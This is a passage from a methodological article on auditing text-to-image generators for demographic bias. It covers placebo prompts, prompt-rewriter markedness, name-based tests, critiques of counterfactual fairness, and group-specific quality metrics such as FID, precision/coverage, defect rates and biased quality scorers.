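where $m_g$ is the effect of mentioning a characteristic at all and $e_g$ is the effect of the group itself. If the placebo captures the effect of a mention, subtracting it leaves the group effect:

$$\hat{e}_g = (\bar{x}_g - \bar{x}_0) - (\bar{x}_p - \bar{x}_0) = \bar{x}_g - \bar{x}_p .$$

The neutral score cancels out. It's still worth collecting, because without it the tester can't tell whether adding a modifier changes anything. When the tester compares two groups, the placebo cancels as well:

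$$\hat{e}_b - \hat{e}_w = \bar{x}_b - \bar{x}_w = (e_b - e_w) + (m_b - m_w) .$$

So the placebo can correct a comparison between a named group and a neutral prompt, but not one between two named groups. Comparing two named groups needs no correction if mentioning race has the same effect for both, because the last bracket is then zero. If the effect differs, the between-group gap includes that difference, and a single placebo can't remove it.

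Suppose the average quality score is 0.70 for "a surgeon", 0.67 for "a left-handed surgeon", 0.62 for "a Black surgeon" and 0.66 for "a White surgeon". The observed gap between Black and White is −0.04. The same four scores are compatible with very different group effects:

| Effect of the mention (Black, White) | Group effect (Black, White) | Gap due to the group |
|---|---|---|
| −0.03, −0.03 | −0.05, −0.01 | −0.04 |
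| −0.02, −0.06 | −0.06, +0.02 | −0.08 |
| −0.05, −0.01 | −0.03, −0.03 | 0 |

In the second row, the unusual wording of "a White surgeon" lowers its score and hides half of the gap. In the last row, the whole gap comes from the mention of a demographic word. Collecting more images wouldn't show which row is right.

A tester can also sort the images from the neutral prompt by the group they appear to show. If some show Black surgeons, comparing them with the images from "a Black surgeon" gives an estimate of $m_b$, because both sets show Black surgeons but only one prompt mentioned race. The same comparison for White surgeons gives $m_w$. This can require many images. If 5% of the neutral images show a Black surgeon, the tester has to generate about 4,000 images to collect 200 of them. Somebody also has to judge race from appearance. If the product has a prompt rewriter, the tester needs to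 see the revised prompts, since the rewriter may have added "Black" to a neutral prompt.

The choice of placebo matters too. "Left-handed" might change which hand holds the scalpel, and generators often have trouble with hands. "Vegetarian" could add food to a portrait, even though the trait itself shouldn't be visible. A safer test uses many placebos and ranks the demographic term among them. With 19 placebos, a demographic term that behaved like any other modifier would have a 1 in 20 chance of getting the lowest score. The ranking still can't separate $m_g$ from $e_g$, but it shows whether the total change is unusual for an added word.

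Hausladen and colleagues use a related subtraction. Before adding any adjective, they found that CLIP matched "a photo of a person" significantly better with Asian women's faces than with those of other groups, and significantly worse with Black men's. A raw score for "a photo of a friendly person" would include that difference. They therefore subtract the neutral score for the same face $i$ and template:

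$$\Delta\cos(i,d) = \cos(i,t_d) - \cos(i,t_0) ,$$

where $t_d$ is the text with adjective $d$ and $t_0$ is the text without it. They then average over faces, adjectives and templates. The result shows how much "friendly" adds for each group. But it only shows what is special about "friendly" if an arbitrary adjective would have added the same amount for everyone, so a placebo adjective would be useful here too.

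Subtracting the placebo's effect from the demographic word's effect works for differences in means, but not for Wasserstein or Jensen-Shannon distances, because they have no direction. The placebo and the word "Black" could shift the outputs equally far from the neutral prompt's outputs in opposite ways, and subtracting one distance from the other would give zero. A tester who uses these distances should compare the group's outputs with the placebo's directly.

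### What a group label adds to text

Text models give the clearest evidence that a demographic label can have different effects for different groups. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short descriptions of imagined people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They used six prompts for each of the 15 combinations of five races or ethnicities and three genders, and sampled 15 answers per prompt from each model, for a total of 2,700 personas.

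Their method looks for words that are unusually common in one group's personas, without a list of stereotypes drawn up in advance. It compares a marked group $s$ with an unmarked group $u$. For a word $w$, let $y_w$ be its count in a group's texts, $n$ the total number of words in those texts, $\alpha_w$ a prior count based on the other personas, and $\alpha_0$ the sum of the prior counts. The difference in log-odds is

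$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w^s+\alpha_w}{n^s+\alpha_0-y_w^s-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y_w^u+\alpha_w}{n^u+\alpha_0-y_w^u-\alpha_w} ,$$

and dividing by its approximate standard error gives

$$z_w = \delta_w \Big/ \sqrt{\frac{1}{y_w^s+\alpha_w}+\frac{1}{y_w^u+\alpha_w}} .$$

A word counts as distinctive if $z_w$ exceeds 1.96. If we leave out the prior, a word that appears 40 times in one group's personas and 10 times in the other's, with 10,000 words for each group, has a $z$ of about 3.9. With counts of 4 and 1, the ratio is the same but $z$ is about 1.2. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word has to pass the test twice, once against White personas and once against personas of men. Words that are common in personas of women or of Asian people generally can still pass, and the list for Asian women includes both "she" and "Asian".

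The distinctive words for White personas in GPT-4's output were mostly about colouring, such as "blue", "fair" and "blonde". "Petite", "delicate" and "silky" stood out for Asian women, and "strength" and "resilience" for Black women. Words such as "culture" and "heritage" stood out for several of the marked groups. The words for nonbinary people were mostly about gender, including "identity", "norms" and "expectations". After removing pronouns and explicit references to race and gender, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the group from the remaining words. It was right 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5.

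Almost none of this language was negative, and GPT-4's personas had an average sentiment of 0.83 on a scale from −1 to 1. Counting words from a list of known stereotypes also worked badly, because GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from a list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did. Both used listed words such as "tall" and "athletic". The word comparison revealed a pattern that neither sentiment scores nor the list would show. Some of the distinctive words may have come from attempts to avoid stereotypes. For example, GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, which suggests that independence is notable in a woman.

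The prompts for the White and male personas also had explicit labels, so the differences can't arise simply because some prompts mentioned race and others didn't. They suggest that a label affects different groups differently. Naming a White person's race mostly led to a description of hair, eyes and skin, while naming another race often brought in ancestry and tradition as well. This is a problem for the subtraction, which assumes that a label has the same effect for every group. But the study had no unlabelled or placebo personas, so it can't show how much of the talk of heritage came from mentioning race in a request for a self-description. Cheng and colleagues also had to decide in advance which groups were unmarked. The models are now old, so the specific words are mainly of historical interest.

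### What a prompt rewriter adds

A prompt rewriter can add the same kind of language before the image generator starts. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) measured this for countries and regions in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and made 31 more versions of each by naming a place and translating the prompt into a language spoken there. They submitted all 8,960 prompts to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and collected the revised prompts through programming interfaces, since the ordinary web products don't display them.

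Their Contextual Markedness Score turns each revised prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and compares the version with a place to the version without one:

$$\text{CMS}(p,m,c) = 1 - \cos\big(e(p,m,\varnothing),\, e(p,m,c)\big) ,$$

where $e$ is the vector for the revised version of prompt $p$ from system $m$, $c$ is the place and language, and $\varnothing$ means no place. A score of 0 means that the two revised prompts have the same vector. The average for the United States was between 0.21 and 0.31 depending on the system, the lowest in all three. The United Kingdom was next, at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest markedness, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3. Middle Eastern and North African places followed closely.

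Some difference is desirable, because a living room in Cairo needn't look like one in Chicago, but the unevenness of the differences suggests an American default. The scores also contain noise, because two revisions of an identical prompt would usually differ, and the study doesn't subtract this baseline variation. The American score of 0.21 to 0.31 therefore can't all be due to American content. The Finnish score doesn't isolate the effect of place, because the language changed too.

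A second measure, the Cultural Flattening Score, captures whether a rewriter adds the same few words whatever the topic. It averages the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to a place and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest, with Finland reaching 0.55 when the prompts were in Swedish. For these places, 77% to 96% of prompts contained at least one of the ten words. The rewriters added "snow" to Finnish prompts about advertising and politics, and "chalet" and "fondue" were typical for Switzerland. For Egypt they added "pyramid" and "sphinx". The flattening doesn't follow a simple divide between Western and non-Western places, even though the paper's summary emphasises non-Western ones.

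Urman and colleagues then tested whether the revised text changes the pictures. They gave the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's revised versions to two image generators that have no rewriter, Flux 2 Dev and SDXL Lightning, and had another model describe the images. To keep the language constant, they used only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. The average flattening score rose from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux and from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL. Kangaroos became distinctive of Australia only with the revised prompts. India was a partial exception because the generators drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, although the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

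This is good evidence that a rewriter can cause stereotyped content, but not that it causes most of that content. Across the three commercial systems, only 33% to 46% of the terms that were distinctive in the images were already distinctive in the revised prompts. The rest might come from the image generators or from errors in the descriptions.

Urman and colleagues point out that the same measures would work for race and gender, which the study doesn't test. A tester could collect several revisions each of "a surgeon", "a Black surgeon", "a White surgeon" and "a left-handed surgeon", then score them all against the neutral revisions. Comparing neutral revisions with one another would give the noise floor. Collecting revisions takes much less compute than generating images, and the tester can read the added words directly.

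### Using a name instead

A tester can avoid the explicit label by using a name. A request for a picture of "Dr Jennifer Walsh, a surgeon" indicates a woman without making gender the subject. Names are also closer to ordinary use, since people often write about a named person but rarely about "a woman surgeon" or "a White surgeon".

Using a name doesn't remove markedness, however. Dawkins found that the tendency to read "person" as a man persisted when names replaced words such as "he" and "she". Names also go in and out of fashion, so "Ethel" suggests an older woman than "Madison" does, and parents of different incomes and levels of education tend to choose different names. If the names for one group suggest younger or poorer people, testers may mistake an effect of age or class for an effect of race. An image generator may also reproduce the appearance of a famous person who has the name.

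Using more than one name per group, as the pain-management audit did with two, reduces the effect of any single name's associations, but not of associations that all the group's names share. The tester can use birth records to match names by typical year of birth, and ask people what age, class and race each name suggests. If no pair matches on everything, it is better to report the results for each name than to average them into a single gap.

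Names can also make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the true gap between Black and White surgeons is 10 percentage points. If a name meant to suggest a Black surgeon produces one in only 60% of images and a White surgeon in the rest, while the comparison name always produces a White surgeon, the test will find a gap of about 6 points. Testers can check who appears in an image, but when the system refuses, it is harder to tell how it interpreted the name.

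Labels and names measure different things, so a tester with the budget for both should keep the results separate. A gap that appears with labels but not with names could be an effect of mentioning race, or the names may have been weak signals of race.

### Whether a group can be changed on its own

Testers use placebos and matched names to try to change one thing at a time. Some critics argue that this is impossible for race and sex, no matter how carefully testers write the prompts.

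Critics object to the definition of discrimination behind counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). According to Phenomenal World (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl took a similar test from an American court case. The test is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

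Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model is wrong to treat race as something a researcher could switch while keeping a person, neighbourhood or school otherwise identical. She regards race as a social category made up of meanings and practices, so her objection goes beyond the common complaint that nobody can carry out such a switch. She also calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes an action and condemns it. On her view, establishing discrimination requires an account of what the category means in a society and a moral theory of what is fair given that meaning, neither of which a measured difference can provide.

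Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to sex in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that a researcher can intervene on one pathway without altering how the others work. A graph might contain an arrow from sex to time spent on childcare, and another from childcare to hiring. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the things treated as effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If the expectation of caring for children is part of being a woman in a given society, a researcher cannot change sex while holding that expectation fixed. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) makes the related point that switching race on and off while holding everything else constant reduces race to skin type.

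A common reply is that researchers can study the perception of race. An employer reacts to what the name on a résumé suggests, and a researcher can change that name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in causal inference and note that its supporters often equate the effect of perceived race with racial discrimination. They examine whether the two are equivalent, because courts might accept or reject discrimination claims by assuming that they are.

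For a generative model, the reply can be even narrower. The tester changes a word rather than a person, as in Garg and colleagues' approach, so an ordinary experiment can show whether the system refuses prompts containing "a Black surgeon" more often than prompts containing "a White surgeon." The result applies only to those words in those prompts. It doesn't establish that the system would treat Black users worse, or that the difference is unjust.

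How much this matters depends on the outcome. No theory of race makes a sixth finger part of being Black, so drawing malformed hands more often for one group is a fault under any of them. Hair is harder to judge. If the Black surgeon has braids and the White surgeon has straight hair, the tester has to decide whether the generator has drawn the requested group or added a stereotype. A run-down clinic is easier to call a stereotype, but that judgement also relies on knowing what such a picture means in a society where people associate Black neighbourhoods with poverty. Kohler-Hausmann's argument is strongest here, because measuring the difference between clinics doesn't explain why it is objectionable.

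Her argument also applies to the three-way design. Writing the change as $m_g + e_g$ assumes that mentioning a group and belonging to it have separate effects that add up, which is a modularity assumption. If being unmarked is part of what it means to be White in a particular society, the odd sound of "a White surgeon" isn't just noise to subtract. The sum can still roughly correct for the effects of adding any word, but $e_g$ shouldn't be read as the effect of race with everything else removed. The safest figures to report are the scores for each prompt, including the neutral and placebo prompts, with the exact wording beside them.

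## Measuring quality and detail in images of different groups

A generator's average image quality mostly reflects the people it draws by default. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight image generators, more than 80% of the faces from six of them looked between 20 and 39 years old. Suppose 95% of a generator's surgeons are young and 5% are old, and that 10% of the young ones and 40% of the old ones have malformed faces. The overall defect rate is 11.5%, which doesn't show that a user who asks for an older surgeon is four times as likely to get a malformed face as one who asks for a young surgeon.

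Quality also consists of several properties, and a model can score high on one and low on another. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 generators on a benchmark called HEIM. Openjourney's win rate against the other models was 84% for aesthetics but only 8% for realism. A swap test therefore needs a separate score for each property. The tester also has to decide whether a lower score makes the picture worse for the user or only different.

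### Realism and the choice of reference photos

Lee and colleagues asked at least five people to rate how much each image looked like a real photo, on a scale from 1 to 5. Real photographs averaged 4.48, and no generator scored above 3. Those generators are now old, but the same kind of rating would work in a swap test, provided the raters see all the groups' images mixed together and don't know what the tester is comparing.

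Ratings are expensive, so many evaluations compare generated images with real photographs automatically. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe what it shows. The Fréchet distance, usually known as FID, compares the averages and spreads of these features:

$$F = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

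where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$). Lower is better. With a single feature, this reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. Suppose the real photos have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Generated images with a mean of 0.5 and the right spread get a distance of 0.25. So do images with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, although their only fault is that they are too alike.

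Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, used separate measures for realism and variety. Both start by drawing a ball around each real photo in the space of features, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the real photos. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball, and coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated image. For $n$ generated images $g_i$ and $m$ real photos with balls $B_j$,

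$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[g_i\in\bigcup_j B_j\Big],\qquad C=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, i: g_i\in B_j\big].$$

A generator that returned the same perfect portrait a thousand times would have a precision of 1 and a coverage close to 0.

In a swap test, each group needs its own reference photos, and these alone can create a gap between the groups' scores. As a simple example, suppose the photos lie on a line and the ball around each one reaches to its nearest neighbour. If one group's photos are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the last ball ends at 4. If the other group's are at 0, 2, 4 and 6, it ends at 8. A generated image 1.5 units beyond the last photo then counts as unrealistic for the first group but realistic for the second, so the test is easier for the group with more varied photos.

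Hall and colleagues used pictures of objects to compare regions of the world. They prompted five generators with the name of an object alone and with "{object} in {region}", and prompted most of them with "{object} in {country}" too. Their main reference set, GeoDE, contains photos taken by residents of six regions. They used 180 photos of each of 27 objects from each region, about 29,000 in total, and generated the same number of images with each generator and type of prompt.

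When the prompt named no region, the same generated images were compared with reference photos from each region. Precision and coverage were similar for all six regions, so differences between the reference photos were not causing much of a gap. When the prompt named a region, Africa, East Asia and West Asia tended to score lower than Europe and the Americas on both measures. For stoves, precision differed by up to 70% between regions within a single generator. Naming a country instead of a region raised coverage for most generators and regions.

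The result for Africa depended on the reference photos. Naming the region generally lowered the scores with GeoDE but raised them with DollarStreet, a second set whose photographers had sought out "poor and remote environments". Hall and colleagues explain that the stereotyped pictures probably resembled DollarStreet's lower-income settings more closely. High precision means only that the generated pictures resemble the chosen photos. A tester comparing pictures of surgeons would face the same choice of reference photos, for example between stock photos and hospital staff pages.

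A tester could also repeat the neutral-prompt check with people by comparing one set of images generated from the prompt "a surgeon" with photos of each group. The results would be harder to interpret, because if the neutral images mostly show White men, they will match the photos of White men better for that reason alone.

In *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models*, Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024) measured the gap separately for objects and backgrounds. They tested one latent diffusion model from the same family. One program outlined the named object, and a second computed features from either the object or the background alone. Images in which the first program found no object still counted, so these failures lowered the score.

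Most of the difference was in the backgrounds. Background coverage for Southeast Asia, the highest-scoring region, was twice that for Africa, the lowest. For objects, the highest regional coverage was only 1.2 times the lowest. Precision could also be low because of the setting rather than a technical fault. The generator often put European cooking pots outdoors, on stone or beside foliage, whereas the real photos showed them indoors. Such a picture may be sharp and well drawn but still unsuitable for someone who wanted a kitchen scene.

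Sureddy and colleagues closed much of the gap by changing the grammar of the prompt. When they replaced "car in Europe" with "European car", and did the same for the other objects and regions, background coverage rose from 0.278 to 0.423 in the worst region and from 0.383 to 0.461 on average. The worst region's shortfall from the average therefore fell from 0.105 to 0.038. The phrase "in Africa" may have led the generator to draw a landscape. "A surgeon who is Black" and "a Black surgeon" might also give different gaps, which is another reason to use several templates.

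### Matching the rest of the prompt

A realistic picture can still leave out what the user asked for. The usual automatic check for this is CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt. In HEIM, CLIPScore's correlation with people's ratings of how well images matched their prompts was only 0.42.

Hall and colleagues made two useful changes. They scored each image against the name of the object alone, so the region's name couldn't directly affect the score. They also reported the 10th percentile of the scores, because the worst images were the most informative about failures. This showed that one paid generator often drew an outdoor scene without the requested object once the prompt named a region. The regional gaps differed between generators. The most consistent generator did best for Europe and worst for Africa, while the paid one did worst for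 Europe and best for the Americas.

When prompts ask for surgeons from different groups, CLIP can score every image against the same caption, "a photo of a surgeon". The scores are still unfair, because CLIP matches even "a photo of a person" better with some groups' faces than with others'. A simpler check is to ask people whether each image shows a surgeon.

HEIM measured fairness by how much changing a caption affected how well the image matched it. Lee and colleagues took captions of everyday scenes, substituted gender terms or rewrote the captions in African American dialect, and compared the results with those for the original captions. At least five people rated each image, and each aspect of the benchmark had at least 100 images. Around half of the 26 generators did worse after the gender and dialect changes. The largest drop the researchers mention is 0.25 points out of 5, for Openjourney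 with the dialect captions.

This is weak evidence of unequal treatment. Even if the changes had no effect, random variation would make about half of the generators look worse. About half also did worse on the benchmark's test of spelling mistakes, a useful baseline, by up to 0.2 points. If ratings varied between images with a standard deviation of 1, and there were 100 unpaired images on each side, the standard error of a difference would be 0.14. A drop of 0.25 would then be unremarkable as the largest of 26.

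Swapping "man" and "woman" changes who is in the picture, while the dialect captions imitate a different user asking for the same picture. Comparing changed captions with original ones, rather than women with men, could also understate a consistent gap against women, because the gap would partly cancel out if the substitutions went in both directions.

### Whether the requested group appears

If a user asks for a woman surgeon and gets a man, the image is wrong, however good it looks. The tester can measure the error rate as the share of images that don't show the requested group.

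In *INFELM*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for nine generators, including DALL·E 3, Flux Schnell and several versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated 100 images for each of 246 prompts, some of which included a demographic term, such as "a female lawyer" or "an Asian firefighter". Automatic classifiers then labelled the gender and skin tone of the people in the pictures.

| Generator | Gender errors | Skin tone errors |
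|---|---|---|
| SDXL Lightning | 0.2% | 62.8% |
| Flux Schnell | 0.3% | 67.5% |
| DALL·E 3 | 1.9% | 48.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.8% | 67.9% |
| RealisticVision 6.0 | 6.4% | 74.8% |
| Average of all nine | 2.9% | 66.8% |

The two columns differ sharply, but the skin tone figures probably overstate how often the generators failed. The classifier sorts people into five bands of skin tone, while the example prompts name racial groups. An Asian firefighter can have any of several skin tones, so a picture may satisfy the user and still count as an error. Jin and colleagues attribute the errors to inaccurate or missing descriptions of skin tone in the training captions, and note that SDXL Lightning's errors were usually close to the expected tone.

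These rates are also averages over all the groups. A gender error rate of 3% could mean 3% for both women and men, or 6% for women and none for men. Only the second is a gap between groups. Howard and colleagues could spot the high failure rate for Middle Eastern women only because they counted each race separately.

Splitting the errors by group creates a new problem, because the classifier may be better at recognising some groups than others. Let $q_g$ be the true share of images that show the requested group $g$, $s_g$ the share of those images that the classifier recognises, and $f_g$ the share of wrong images that it accepts. The measured share is

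$$m_g = q_g s_g + (1-q_g)f_g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_g = \frac{m_g-f_g}{s_g-f_g}.$$

If the generator always draws the right group, but the classifier recognises 98% of images of one group and 85% of another, the test shows a false gap of 13 percentage points. To correct for this, the tester needs hand-labelled images of every group.

Even people's labels can be unreliable. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared the labels that two human raters and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to 300 generated faces. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each person and the model. For the category Hispanic, agreement among all three was only 0.463, and 59% of the disagreements were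 between Hispanic and White. If a test finds that a generator fails to draw Hispanic surgeons, the result might therefore mostly reflect disagreement about who looks Hispanic.

Some failures appear only when a prompt describes two people. In April 2024, The Verge reported that Meta's image generator repeatedly failed to draw an Asian man with a white woman. The reporter changed the wording, asking for friends as well as spouses, and mostly got two Asian people. This informal swap test revealed a failure that a test of single portraits could miss, because the generator might draw Asian men and white women well separately.

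A proper test of couples would cover every pairing. With four racial groups, that means 16 prompts for a man and a woman. Single portraits provide a baseline. If the generator gets the person wrong in 2% of those, and errors for the two people in a couple are independent, it should get at least one of them wrong in about 4% of couples. A much higher rate for one pairing would suggest a problem with that combination. Readers can't work out such a rate from the news report, or tell whether the fault lay in the generator, a prompt rewriter or a filter.

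### Human ratings of faces

In *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the quality of generated faces from eight groups, one for each combination of two sexes and four ethnicities. The faces came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realism, a version of Stable Diffusion tuned for realistic photos. For most images, the prompt was "A photo of the face of" followed by a name. The names came from lists of celebrities and of ordinary people that GPT-3.5 generated for each group.

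The researchers first tried explicit labels, such as "Indian man", but the resulting faces looked too similar. The ratings therefore apply to prompts that imply the group through a name, and may not hold for prompts that state it.

There were three surveys, each with 120 images, or 30 for each ethnicity, and 85 participants. Average quality on the 5-point scale was:

| Faces | East Asian | Black | Indian | White | Largest gap |
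|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, ordinary names | 4.463 | 4.401 | 4.394 | 4.515 | 0.121 |
| Realism, celebrities | 4.253 | 4.240 | 4.045 | 4.097 | 0.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, celebrities | 4.121 | 4.149 | 4.112 | 4.039 | 0.110 |

The gaps between women and men were smaller still, at most 0.031. Rosenberg and colleagues say people rated images of majority groups higher, but White faces were rated highest in only one of the three surveys and lowest in another. The differences between groups were statistically significant for both sets of Realism images but not for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

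With 30 images per ethnicity, a single failure can matter. One face rated 2 instead of 4.2 would lower the group's average by 0.07. Each original image received about 15 ratings because it appeared next to five edited versions. If the significance test treated these ratings as independent, it overstated the evidence. The researchers had left out Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of people with ordinary names because the quality was too poor, so the surveys can't show whether those failures were more common for some ethnicities.

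The larger gaps appeared when an editing method changed the faces, such as by adding sunglasses or making the person look older. For Realism's celebrity faces, raters judged the edit correct for 80.7% of Indian faces and 51.2% of White faces. Quality fell by 0.592 points for White faces and by 0.085 for Black faces. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Black faces had the lowest share of correct edits, at 65.2%, compared with 79.9% for East Asian faces. Testing only the first image would miss these differences, although many users edit the images they generate.

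Rosenberg and colleagues also analyze mathematically how skewed training data affects a generator. Suppose group $a$ makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population and a share $\beta$ of the training images. They show that even a very large training set leaves an error that depends on $|\alpha-\beta|$, because the generator learns the wrong proportions. This explains how often each group appears for a neutral prompt, but not why pictures of a named group are worse, because with unlimited data the generator would learn perfectly what each group looks like.

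Limited data can explain why image quality is lower for a smaller group. The error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If two groups vary equally, the error for a group with 5% of the images is $\sqrt{95/5}$, or about 4.4, times the error for a group with 95%. In a small check of their theory, the researchers used an older kind of generator trained on celebrity photos, more than 58% of which showed women. Most of the low-quality outliers among the generated faces were men.

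### Defects in faces and hands

An average rating can hide the failures that users notice most, so it helps to count them separately. Annotators who don't see the prompt can follow written rules to mark each picture for misplaced eyes, fused fingers or extra fingers. The defect rate is the proportion of pictures marked, so it can be compared between groups with the same test used for refusal rates.

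The hard part of comparing defect rates is choosing the denominator. Suppose 80% of one group's pictures and 40% of the other's show hands, and in each group a quarter of the pictures with hands have a malformed one. The defect rates are then 20% and 10% of all pictures, even though the generator draws hands equally well for both groups. The rate among all pictures measures how often users receive a malformed hand, while the rate among pictures with visible hands measures how well the generator draws them. Reporting both shows whether the gap comes from poor drawing or from a difference in pose.

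Automatic filters would also hide these defects. Mucher and colleagues kept only faces that a face detector scored above 0.85. This is sensible for comparing facial features, but it would discard many malformed faces.

### Objects, backgrounds and sharpness

Testers can estimate how detailed the images are by running an object detector on each one and comparing the average number of objects per group. If the model shows a man in an operating theatre with a lamp, a monitor and three colleagues but a woman against a plain wall, the counts will differ. But detectors find only the kinds of objects they were trained to recognise, so a picture full of specialised surgical equipment might score lower than one with a chair and a vase.

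HEIM also includes a measure of visual complexity, the fractal coefficient, from an analysis of Jackson Pollock's drip paintings. One common way to calculate a fractal dimension is to lay a grid over the outlines in a picture and count the squares that contain part of an outline. If halving the width of the squares multiplies the count from $N_1$ to $N_2$, the dimension is

$$D = \frac{\log(N_2/N_1)}{\log 2}.$$

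Halving the box size doubles the number of boxes needed to cover a simple line, so the line has a fractal dimension of 1. An outline for which the number triples has a dimension of about 1.58. Foliage and clutter score high, and a studio backdrop scores low. Lee and colleagues used this fractal coefficient as a measure of aesthetics, but a user who wants a professional portrait may prefer the plain backdrop.

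Sharpness measures fine contrast. A common method compares the brightness $I$ of each pixel with that of its four neighbours and takes the variance over the whole picture:

$$S=\mathrm{Var}\big[I(x+1,y)+I(x-1,y)+I(x,y+1)+I(x,y-1)-4I(x,y)\big].$$

Multiplying every brightness value by $c$ multiplies the score $S$ by $c^2$. A face with the same detail but half the brightness would therefore score a quarter as much, which could make a generator look worse at drawing people with dark skin. Dividing $S$ by the square of the average brightness in the same region removes this effect. Measuring the face separately is also better, since photographers often blur the background of a portrait on purpose.

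| What the tester measures | When a difference makes one group's pictures worse |
|---|---|
| Requested group or main subject missing | Whenever it happens |
| Malformed faces or hands | Almost always, unless the user asked for distortion |
| Lower precision or higher Fréchet distance | If the reference photos resemble what the user wants |
| Lower coverage | When users need varied pictures, but not for a single good portrait |
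| Fewer objects or a simpler background | If the prompt asked for a setting or the user needs one |
| Lower sharpness | If the face or another important part is blurred |

A consistent difference between groups may matter even when more detail isn't better. If men usually appear at work and women usually pose, the pictures associate them with different roles, which is a matter of stereotyping rather than picture quality.

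### What newer audits measure

Mucher and colleagues tested fast, inexpensive versions of three image generators, Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Each generator made 100 images for each of 150 prompts, for a total of 15,000 per generator. There were 50 prompts each for occupations, surnames and places, such as "A person from Baltimore", and none named a race. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the people in the images by apparent race, and the researchers compared the shares with US census figures.

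All three generators depicted Black people less often than their census share would predict. Imagen 4 Fast produced only 172 images of people Gemini classified as Black. This audit mainly measures who appears when the prompt gives an indirect clue, so it isn't a swap test of quality.

Mucher and colleagues report a measure they describe as image quality, but it measures how alike the images are. They take the average similarity between images within a group and subtract the average similarity to images of other groups. Images classified as Black were more alike than those of any other group in all three generators, with a gap of 0.110 for faces from Flux Schnell. In Imagen 4 Fast, faces with the darkest skin had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for the next band, though the darkest band had only 40 images.

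Sameness is a fault when a user wants several different people, but each picture could still be excellent. Some of the sameness may come from the prompts. If most of a generator's Black faces come from prompts containing a few place names or surnames, they will share whatever those prompts add. Every prompt also asked for a standard ID photo with a clean background, which made faces easier to classify but removed most of the detail that a quality comparison could use.

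Neither this audit nor INFELM shows whether the generators they tested produce worse images of some named groups, because INFELM averages its errors over groups and the audit never names a group by race. The ratings from Rosenberg and colleagues are separated by group, but they cover models that are now several generations old. *SynthFaces* (2026), a dataset of artificial faces balanced by age, race and gender, still lists less realistic or less varied images of under-represented groups as a possible limitation.

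## When the automatic quality score is itself biased

Many evaluations use a quality scorer instead of human raters. But scorers are trained on people's ratings and choices, so if those favour one group's pictures, the scores probably will too.

### How quality scorers are trained

The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image without using the prompt. CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers, and a small network converts these into a predicted rating from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected using this predictor.

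Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the score's training ratings came from. About 60% of the 428,632 training images came from an English-language photography competition site. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and 18 volunteers rated the rest. In each of the two smaller sets, at least half the images had only one rating. LAION's founder decided how to combine the three sets largely by his own taste.

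PickScore, ImageReward and HPS take the prompt into account and are trained on people's comparisons of images. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where users typed a prompt and chose which of two images they preferred. They trained PickScore, a modified version of CLIP, on 583,747 of these examples from 4,375 users. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators who rated each image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images, which produced 136,892 compared pairs. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) used comparisons of images from nine generators and a set of ordinary photographs. *HPSv3* (2025) gives the v2 total as 798,000 choices.

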